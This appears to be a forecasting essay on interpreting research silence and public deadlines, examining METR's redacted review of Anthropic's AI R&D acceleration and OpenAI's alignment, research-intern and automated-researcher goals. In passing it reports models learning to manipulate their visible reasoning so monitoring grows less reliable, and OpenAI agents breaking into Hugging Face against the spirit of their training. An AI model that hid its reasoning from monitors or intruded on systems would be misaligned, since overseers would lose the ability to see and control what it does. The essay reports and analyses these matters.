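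The argument no longer holds if publishing harms the laboratory. Suppose it helps competitors so much that the laboratory loses 3 points. Then only the laboratories with 8, 9 and 10 points publish, and the other seven stay silent, including one with a respectable 7. Security concerns have the same effect if a result would help attackers. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out another exception. If outsiders can't be sure that a laboratory has any result yet, it can stay silent about a bad one and they may think it has none.

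Some silence is also planned. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, find that the best way to motivate a worker can be to give no feedback at first and full information later. A worker can't infer anything from silence in the first phase, because everyone gets it.

Bayes' rule turns these arguments into numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a laboratory a 30% chance of being on track. A laboratory that is on track has an 80% chance of publishing a certain milestone by a certain month. One that is off track has a 20% chance, perhaps because it can present a minor result as the milestone. If the month passes in silence:

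P(on track | silence) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%

The result depends on how much more likely a laboratory is to stay silent when it is off track than when it is on track. Every row of this table uses the same 30% starting point.

| Situation | Chance of publishing if on track | If off track | On track, given silence | On track, given publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
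| Laboratories like to publish good news | 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| Competitors would copy the result | 30% | 15% | 26% | 46% |
| No milestone is due yet | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Successful laboratories hide results, struggling ones advertise | 20% | 40% | 36% | 18% |

In the last row, a laboratory's silence slightly raises the probability that the problem will be solved by the deadline. This is plausible because a laboratory with a valuable method has reason to keep it secret, while one that is short of money has reason to announce something.

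A second silence may add little evidence, because some laboratories never publish milestones. If the forecaster treats two silences as independent, the 10% falls to under 3%. But suppose half of all laboratories never publish milestones, whether or not they reach them, and the other half behave as in the first row. One silence then lowers the chance from 30% to 22%, and a second lowers it only to 21%, because by then the laboratory is probably one that never publishes. Silence is more worrying from a laboratory that announced its last three milestones promptly.

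A public deadline makes a laboratory's silence easier to interpret if the deadline comes with dated milestones. Without them, a laboratory with a five-year goal can say nothing for four years, and nobody can tell whether a report is late.

Medicine has one good measurement of how often unpublished results are positive. American drug companies have to give the Food and Drug Administration the results of their trials even if they never publish them. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical literature. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of them. Of the 36 that were negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. So a reader who knew that a trial had finished but could find no publication should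 have put the chance of a positive result at 1 in 23. The agency agreed with only 77% of the results published as positive.

Those trials had finished, and the companies had strong reasons to publicize a success. Researchers working on an unsolved problem have more innocent reasons to stay silent, so drawing the same inference from their silence would be much too harsh.

### How much evidence there is about deadlines

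There is very little direct evidence that research deadlines change what teams disclose. The models show what self-interested people would do, and the antidepressant trials show that people hide bad results, but neither compares teams that have a public deadline with similar teams that don't. Nobody seems to have done a proper study, which would collect goals with and without deadlines from the same field, count the progress reports on each, and later check whether the silent teams had been behind.

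Deadlines for disclosure itself are better documented, and many are missed. American law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that sponsors had met this deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials, and that 64% had results posted by the time they checked. Unlike companies that miss their own dates for progress reports, these sponsors could be fined more than $10,000 a day, but regulators hadn't imposed any fines.

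An announced date also implies that the team is close enough to finish by then. Software companies have long had reasons to exaggerate how close they are. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 for release the following spring, and shipped it in November 1985. People in the industry call such products vaporware. An early announcement can persuade customers to wait instead of buying from a competitor, and can deter competitors from entering the market. Suppose a competitor must spend $20 million to enter a market worth $50 million to whoever arrives first. With a 50% chance of being first, it expects to earn $25 million and enters. If an announcement cuts that chance to 30%, it expects $15 million and stays out, whether or not the announcement was true.

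Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao concluded in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) that some companies probably announced products too early on purpose to keep competitors out. They used a model of competing firms and data on software announcements from the 1980s and 1990s. It is hard to infer intent from dates, however, because an honest company that badly underestimated how long its work would take (the planning fallacy) would have much the same record.

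Research laboratories have similar reasons to name an early date, but they have more to lose if competitors believe it, because a date that makes a problem look solvable may attract other teams. A deadline can also lead researchers to announce success prematurely at the end of a project, as the genome teams did in June 2000 when they celebrated an unfinished draft.

### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

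The clearest recent example of a company withholding evidence of progress concerns the speed of AI research and involves no deadline. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

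METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

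The evidence left in the report is much weaker than the conclusion. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. From these figures alone, a reader can't easily tell a doubling from a modest improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden material had several reasonable interpretations.

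In this case, Anthropic was making rapid progress while staying silent about its internal measurements, as in the row of the table where competitors would copy a result. Someone who had taken this silence as a sign of slow research would have been wrong.

A laboratory with a deadline wants to look fast, whereas Anthropic has some reason to look slow, because fast progress there raises safety concerns. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would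 have been more informative.

The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

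An outside evaluator can reduce the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. METR saw information that competitors couldn't and told the public its conclusions. A laboratory with a research deadline could similarly let an evaluator confirm a milestone without publishing the method. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, and the laboratory would need to agree in advance that the evaluator could announce a failure.

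Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, asked for the full METR report in November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the company from sharing it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

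## OpenAI's deadlines for alignment and for an automated researcher

OpenAI has set itself three public research deadlines. In 2023 it gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2025 it announced that it would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Goal | Announced | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
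| Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Dropped |
| Build an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met as reworded |
| Build an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The labels for the alignment goal and the intern are both close calls.

### Four years to solve alignment

OpenAI set its alignment goal on 5 July 2023, when it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the goal as "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it had no way to steer such a system. Its methods relied on people judging what a model did, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter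 than they are.

The team didn't plan to solve the whole problem itself. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, describes a plan in two stages: build a trustworthy AI system that is about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest. Before trusting that system, the researchers wanted to do three things:

1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them, and learn how it behaves on tasks that nobody can check.
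2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to misbehave on purpose, and confirm that the tests catch the worst of them.

In a footnote, OpenAI required a solution to come with evidence and arguments strong enough to "convince the machine learning and safety community". This left the verdict to outsiders, as IBM later did with quantum advantage, and neither company named a panel or said how many people had to be convinced. Safety researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, so some would probably reject any solution. The vagueness of the criterion matters only if the result is close. If hardly anyone thinks in July 2027 that the problem is solved, the goal has failed however the criterion is interpreted.

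OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and "not guaranteed to succeed". The company said it was optimistic but gave no probability.

### The promised computing power

The company backed the goal with a pledge of computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to that amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, so the four-year pledge was subject to sixteen budget reviews.

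These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike supported their account when he wrote publicly, after resigning, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

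Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule. Work by other groups since 2024 would also count, because the company pledged the computing power to the problem, not to the team, and expected "many teams" to contribute. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much computing power it uses for alignment.

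The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. For example, a hypothetical company that has secured 100 units pledges 20 of them and uses 5 of those each year. If its total use is 100 units in the first year and doubles every year, the pledge amounts to 5% of that total in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months into the four years, and moved its members to other work. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback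 loop". Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical methods for future models, which the four-year goal required, to testing models already in development.

The deadline seems to have attracted mainly a promise of resources.

### Alignment ten months before the deadline

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two long posts on the state of its research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer".

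Safe self-improvement differs slightly from the 2023 goal. A company could know how to align a superintelligence and still lack the security or legal authority to build one. But Pachocki's essay deals directly with the technical problem, and it can be compared with the 2023 list of tasks.

Pachocki wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of how models behave in situations that people can't check, and that one seems unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's main way of detecting trouble has been to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down. Models' behaviour is also still uneven. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they kept to a rule against tricking people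 but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Pachocki also reported progress, and described the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

OpenAI's timetable may be the best evidence that the company is no longer working towards its July 2027 deadline. The 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and then have it solve the problem. OpenAI now expects its automated researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, in March 2028, eight months after the problem was supposed to be solved. The research intern may help before then. But in a podcast in the spring, Pachocki didn't expect any system in 2026 that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment", according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

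"Dropped" is the best label for the goal, because OpenAI disbanded the team and scheduled its main tool for after the deadline. Neither September post mentions the 2027 date, and nor does *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), the company's plan from June. The plan mentions making "sufficient progress on alignment" but gives no date or test for it. A cautious judge could prefer "not yet due", since the deadline is still seven months away and OpenAI still does a lot of alignment research. The choice of label won't change any base rate before the goal comes due in July. If OpenAI convinced the research community by then, the outcome would become "met as stated".

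### The research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Pachocki shared what he called internal goals (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026, the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power. Altman wrote on X that the company aimed to run its automated research systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

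Both men warned that they might fail. Pachocki said they "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Altman said on the livestream, "we have set goals and missed them miserably before", and wrote on X that "we may totally fail at this goal". He called the dates plausible but gave no probability.

Nobody on the livestream defined an intern. The first usable definition came on 20 March 2026, when Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* that the company was looking for a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). In the podcast, he added that an intern needs more specific instructions than a full researcher, such as a particular idea for improving a model, and that he thought the company was on track.

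OpenAI said in its post of 6 September that, "according to our measurements", it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research work "under human direction", including jobs that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

There is a good case for accepting this. The most demanding part of the definition, tasks lasting a few days, had been in print for almost six months by September, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition then to fit its results. In March it wasn't clear that the company would pass. The definition also fairly describes what human interns do, since they get specific tasks and plenty of help. OpenAI's systems can clearly do difficult research of some kinds, as its agents showed two days later by settling the Navier–Stokes problem.

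The evidence in the post is weaker than this case suggests, because most of it measures how much researchers use AI agents, not what the agents achieve. The most widely repeated figure is that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so 3.1 of them is 24.8 hours, about what one agent per researcher would log by running around the clock, whether or not it got anything done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, which is more than OpenAI claimed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately describes the figure as the amount of work the company gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

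Spending is no better as a measure of success. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing power a day at OpenAI's public prices, and in November *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a lot.

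The post's best evidence is the rate at which agents finished the tasks researchers gave them, which rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate. The success rate overstates what agents can do if researchers hand over only tasks they expect an agent to manage, but its rise understates progress if they delegate harder work as agents improve.

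OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the post's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

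This is fast progress, but agents are still far from doing several days' work alone. If a three-day task consists of three one-day pieces, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of finishing each, its chance of finishing all three is about 4%. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Heaven interviewed, warned that errors add up this way when an agent does one task after another. Agents can sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the true chance may be higher.

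Pachocki said in the October 2025 livestream that models could already do tasks that take people about five hours, judging by their results in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. In the November figures a year later, agents working alone on OpenAI's research still failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Competition problems are well defined and come with a clear test, which most research tasks lack. Within OpenAI's research, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

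The agents look much more like interns when they have human help. If people still had to step in on half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, the overall success rate in October would have been about 70%. Whether OpenAI met its goal therefore depends heavily on the words "under human direction", which set no limit on how much help researchers can give. The definition also has no required success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in fifty would satisfy "can carry out".

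Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI did everything itself, from setting the goal to grading the result. Self-grading is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't make the result wrong, and the company published several figures that count against it. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's September definition of the intern leaves out the October 2025 promise that it would meaningfully accelerate the company's researchers. As evidence that research has become faster, OpenAI's post cites the "broader impression many of us have internally" and says that the figures are consistent with this. The post also doesn't say whether the intern runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

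The intern goal should be scored "met as reworded", though it is a mild case. OpenAI wrote the test after announcing the goal and added the words about human direction only when it declared success. A judge who gives "intern" its everyday meaning and trusts the staff's impression could reasonably choose "met as stated". OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by letting outsiders pick 50 recent tasks that each took a researcher two to four days, give them to the system with a fixed amount of human help, and publish how many it finished.

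### The automated researcher

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date since it first announced it, but its description of what it will have by then has changed.

| Date | Who | What is due in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, on the livestream | A "fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects autonomously |
| October 2025 | Altman, on X | A "true automated AI researcher" |
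| March 2026 | Heaven, on OpenAI's plans | A fully automated system of many agents, for problems too large or complex for people |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI systems "may" do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with human researchers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated researcher "that can work under human supervision" |

Some of these changes affect the goal's meaning, although a shorter description can be just a summary. OpenAI hedged the goal if it kept the same target but expressed less confidence in reaching it, and weakened the goal if it chose an easier target.

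The June wording is clearly hedged. Altman and Pachocki described an "internal belief" about what the company "may" have, whereas in the livestream OpenAI had stated a goal. If the June statement is read as the new goal, it is also far weaker than the old one. "A significant fraction" could mean a fifth or two-thirds, and by one measure, agents' share of the hours worked, the company had already reached it. Until June 2026, the month of the plan, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran 3.1 workdays for each human workday, which was 76% of all the hours.

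But Altman and Pachocki probably didn't mean to replace the goal. The same plan lists building an automated AI researcher, without a date, as the first of the company's three main goals. The sentence about March 2028 comes after that and is a forecast. In September OpenAI again attached the date to the researcher itself and reported "strong progress".

The hedge may be partly due to OpenAI's preparations to go public. *奥特曼押注2028* ("Altman bets on 2028"; 新智元, 2026), a Chinese article, notes that the plan came out on the day OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and doubts that this was a coincidence. A company about to go public has legal reasons to present its targets as beliefs that may turn out wrong. The article also gives the plan's original title as "Built to benefit everyone", which OpenAI has since changed to "Built for broad benefit". The sentence about 2028 seems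 to have stayed the same, since the article paraphrases it closely. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't keep a public log of its changes, so it would help to save a copy of the wording now for scoring the goal in 2028.

The September wording is less hedged but still weaker than the original, because it replaces "fully" and "autonomously" with "under human supervision". In the spring podcast, Pachocki distinguished an intern from a truly autonomous researcher by saying that people who want to build something larger with an intern "still need to apply supervision". By that standard, a very good intern could meet OpenAI's current promise for 2028.

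A more generous explanation is that OpenAI has kept its target and added a safety rule. People may supervise a system because it needs help or because they don't want to let it run unwatched. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that automating everything would be dangerous, and Pachocki's September essay argues for keeping people involved in how AI improves. One system might be able to carry out a six-month project alone but have developers who insist on approving each stage, while another gets stuck every week until a person helps it. Both work under human supervision, but only the first is the researcher that OpenAI described in October 2025. OpenAI's September post doesn't make clear which kind of system the company means.

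OpenAI hedged the goal in June and had weakened its wording by September, though perhaps not its ambition. Outsiders still tend to assume the stronger version. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a system that would run independent research projects, and Kahn wrote in September 2026 that it would set its own research questions. OpenAI's September post doesn't promise that, and nobody should hold the company to more than it announced. Pachocki told Heaven that he didn't expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028.

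On the livestream, Altman argued that it was more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to seek a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfied everyone. That was a good argument, but neither the June plan nor the September posts contains a definition that an outsider could test. OpenAI published a partial definition of the intern six months before that deadline and the final one on the day it declared success. If it writes its test for the researcher equally late, it will again be setting the requirements when it already knows roughly what its systems can do.

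The deadline has not passed yet. When it does, outsiders should score the goal against its October 2025 wording. If AI systems are doing half of OpenAI's research by then but still need regular help to finish a large project, the outcome will be "met as reworded" if the company declares success and "missed" if it doesn't.

OpenAI might also delay its automated researcher deliberately. It has promised to slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and after the Hugging Face attack it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Such measures may delay progress less than they seem to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power going to that class of models fell by 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A longer pause would be harder to work around. Pachocki expects progress to depend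 increasingly on whether developers can monitor their systems, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly to help solve alignment, but it may need better alignment before it can safely let one work. If it postponed the researcher for that reason, the outcome would be "re-timed", though postponing it might be the right decision.

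## How to forecast an announced deadline

A forecaster can estimate the odds that an announced deadline will be met in seven steps. The order matters because anyone who starts with the latest news will tend to pick past cases that fit that news.

1. Copy the original wording and date, and save the page.
2. Write a resolution criterion and name who will judge it.
3. Choose two or three reference classes, if possible before looking up how their cases ended.
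4. Compute a base rate for each. If researchers met k of n goals as stated, use (k + 1) / (n + 2).
5. Separately, estimate a hazard rate and apply it to the time left.
6. Adjust for any evidence of progress that these estimates don't already include.
7. Spread the probability over all the outcomes, including "met as reworded", "re-timed" and "dropped".

The formula in step 4 is Laplace's rule. If a laboratory has missed all four of its past goals, the rule gives the next one a 17% chance. After forty misses in a row, it gives 2%.

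### How the wording decides the forecast

People have bet on several questions about OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years. The questions sound alike but are about quite different events.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* stood at 1% in early June 2026, with 218 forecasters. Its deadline is 30 June 2027, five days before OpenAI's own four-year deadline. Because the question is about an announcement, it could in principle resolve Yes on a solution that most researchers reject, or No if OpenAI solves the problem but doesn't announce it.

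Two questions about superintelligence on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, sound like opposites but have different deadlines and criteria. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* stood at 23% in July 2025. It resolves YES if, after 2027 and by the end of 2030, OpenAI officially makes such a statement, or one of its leaders does and the others don't dispute it. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* stood at 21% in September 2025. It can resolve YES only if OpenAI makes the statement before 2030 and its leaders are at least 95% confident that methods they already have would work.

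The two prices add up to 44%, which implies at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement. Both questions resolve NO if the company stays silent or its leaders disagree, so the 23% price doesn't mean there was a 77% chance that OpenAI would solve alignment. Few people traded on either question, so the exact prices aren't very informative.

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full self-improvement. A similar statement in 2028 would probably resolve the first question YES, but this one came almost sixteen months too early to count. It is still good evidence for a probability well above 23% today, because it shows that the company is willing to make such a statement.

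A third question was decided by a rule that its title didn't mention. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027 required an advance about as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. But it would also resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first. It resolved NO on 17 May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team, with more than two and a half years left. If a trader had given the team even odds of surviving, a 20% chance of a breakthrough if it survived and no chance otherwise, the risk of losing the team would have halved the probability of YES from 20% to 10%.

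A milestone's wording can keep a forecast uncertain even after the event. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI announced its research intern, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a milestone it was tracking. The milestone required a system described as "autonomous", and OpenAI had described one that works under human direction.

### The alignment goal as a plausibility check

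Before doing a full forecast, it is worth asking how much faster than usual the work would have to go. Famous mathematical conjectures have a half-life of about 117 years, by AI Impacts' estimate. For an even chance of a solution within four years, the half-life has to be four years:

117 / 4 ≈ 29

In July 2023, an even chance of meeting OpenAI's goal required a hazard rate of 17% a year, about 29 times the 0.6% rate for a famous conjecture. With seven months left, it now requires a rate about 200 times the conjecture's.

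More researchers might raise the hazard rate by a factor of 29. Suppose a typical famous conjecture gets as much attention as three people could give it full time. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to effort, 87 people would be enough. OpenAI's team had about 25, and other teams were working on alignment too. But if the rate rises only with the square root of effort, because people duplicate each other's work and try the best ideas first, it would take about 2,500 people.

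The other candidate is AI, which settled Millennium Prize Problems in 2026 at about 60 times the earlier rate, though that figure comes from only two solutions. If alignment research had sped up as much, to a hazard rate of 38% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining seven months would be 20%. Alignment has no equivalent of a proof checker, so a forecaster might give only a 10% chance that the speed-up carries over. That lowers the overall chance to about 2%, and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI finds a solution but doesn't announce it in time lowers it further, so the 1% on Metaculus looks about right.

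The comparison with conjectures may make a forecast too high or too low. Mathematicians settle a conjecture by proving or refuting it, and AI Impacts counted both. A proof that nobody can align a superintelligence would settle an important question without meeting OpenAI's goal. The company also promised to solve several "core technical challenges". If a project must solve four independent problems and has a 50% chance of solving each, it has a 6% chance of solving them all.

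However, conjectures become famous partly because they have gone unsolved for decades, while alignment is a young field and may still have easy discoveries left. If serious work began in about 2003, Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule would have given a 17% chance in 2023 of a solution within four years. That is seven times the estimate from conjectures, but still well below 50%.

A goal that requires a large speedup may still be achievable, and a forecaster can ask the people who set it where they expect the extra speed to come from. OpenAI's answer in 2023 was an automated alignment researcher, but the company now expects to have its automated researcher only after the alignment deadline.

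### The March 2028 goal: wording and test

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a better example for the full procedure because the company is still pursuing it and nearly 16 months remain.

The forecast should use Jakub Pachocki's wording from the October 2025 livestream because it describes what the system should be able to do, namely deliver larger research projects autonomously. Sam Altman spoke that day only of a "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). "By March" could mean before the month begins, but the forecast below allows until 31 March.

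OpenAI hasn't published a test, so the forecaster has to write one. For example, an outside panel could choose twenty research questions that would each take an experienced OpenAI researcher at least a month. The system gets a question and a fixed amount of computing power. People may approve or stop its steps for safety reasons but may not give technical advice. The goal counts as met if the panel judges at least half of the results to be as good as a researcher's.

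OpenAI may never agree to such a test, so it helps to have a second criterion that relies on public statements. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes one from the company's April 2025 safety framework, whose "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is fully automated AI research and development. A model reaches this level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI wrote this definition six months before it announced the goal, so it can't have chosen the definition to make the goal easier. The level is stricter than the goal, so if OpenAI declares that a model has reached it, the goal has almost certainly been achieved, but the lack of a declaration wouldn't prove failure.

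### Base rates

The closest reference class is the technical goals with deadlines that OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves. OpenAI's research intern goal and three goals from Anthropic's roadmap have come due. None of the four was met as stated, so the base rate by Laplace's rule of succession is 1/6, or 17%.

American weapons programmes are a plausible second reference class if most of the remaining work is engineering. None of the ten systems Marshall and Meckling studied was on time, which gives an 8% chance of meeting the deadline. Weapons programmes usually finish eventually, though. The median overrun in Dwyer's larger sample was 15%, and with an overrun of that size OpenAI's researcher would arrive in August 2028.

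The success rate for a possible third class, famous research deadlines, depends on which ones people remember. The nine past deadlines counted earlier, none of them met as stated, give an estimate of 1/11, or 9%. Adding Apollo, the second desert race, the 2003 genome deadline and the research half of the COVID-19 vaccine target brings the count to four met out of thirteen and raises the estimate to 33%.

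The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has the largest complete record of dated predictions about AI. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. With this many cases, Laplace's rule hardly changes the hit rate, which is 48% with or without it (34/71 or 33/69). But these are observers' forecasts about the next twelve months, graded by the people who made them, so the hit rate is weak evidence of whether a laboratory will finish a hard project on time.

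### Hazard rates

At the rate that famous conjectures are solved, OpenAI would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding by the end of March 2028. People who follow AI research closely expect much faster progress.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and only occasionally need a radically new idea. If so, weapons programmes are a better comparison for this deadline than conjectures are. Clark wrote in May 2026 that AI could not yet come up with radical new ideas, but that autumn's results in mathematics made this harder to believe.

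Clark didn't expect full automation in 2026. If the 60% is spread over 2027 and 2028 at a steady rate, the hazard rate is −ln(0.4) / 2, or 46% a year. The chance of success in the fifteen months to the end of March 2028 is then 44%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident. They wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term roughly means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If "likely" means 60% by the end of 2027 and the same rate continues, the probability is 68% by the end of March 2028.

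That figure should be lower, because OpenAI has promised to slow down if it can't make its systems safe enough, and a government might also intervene. Multiplying it by an 80% chance of no long slowdown gives 54%. The average of this and Clark's 44% is 49%.

Both forecasts are about AI companies in general, and another company might build such a system before OpenAI does. Both also describe more capable systems than the one OpenAI promised, so OpenAI's system ought to arrive sooner. Treating these differences as cancelling out is a guess.

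### Evidence of progress

OpenAI's November figures are encouraging. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished alone rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, so the odds of success grew by a factor of about 3.6. If they keep growing at that pace, agents will finish about 92% of such tasks alone by March 2028.

Even that might not be enough for a month's work. The chance of finishing twenty such tasks in a row would be 0.92²⁰, or 19%, unless agents repaired their own mistakes.

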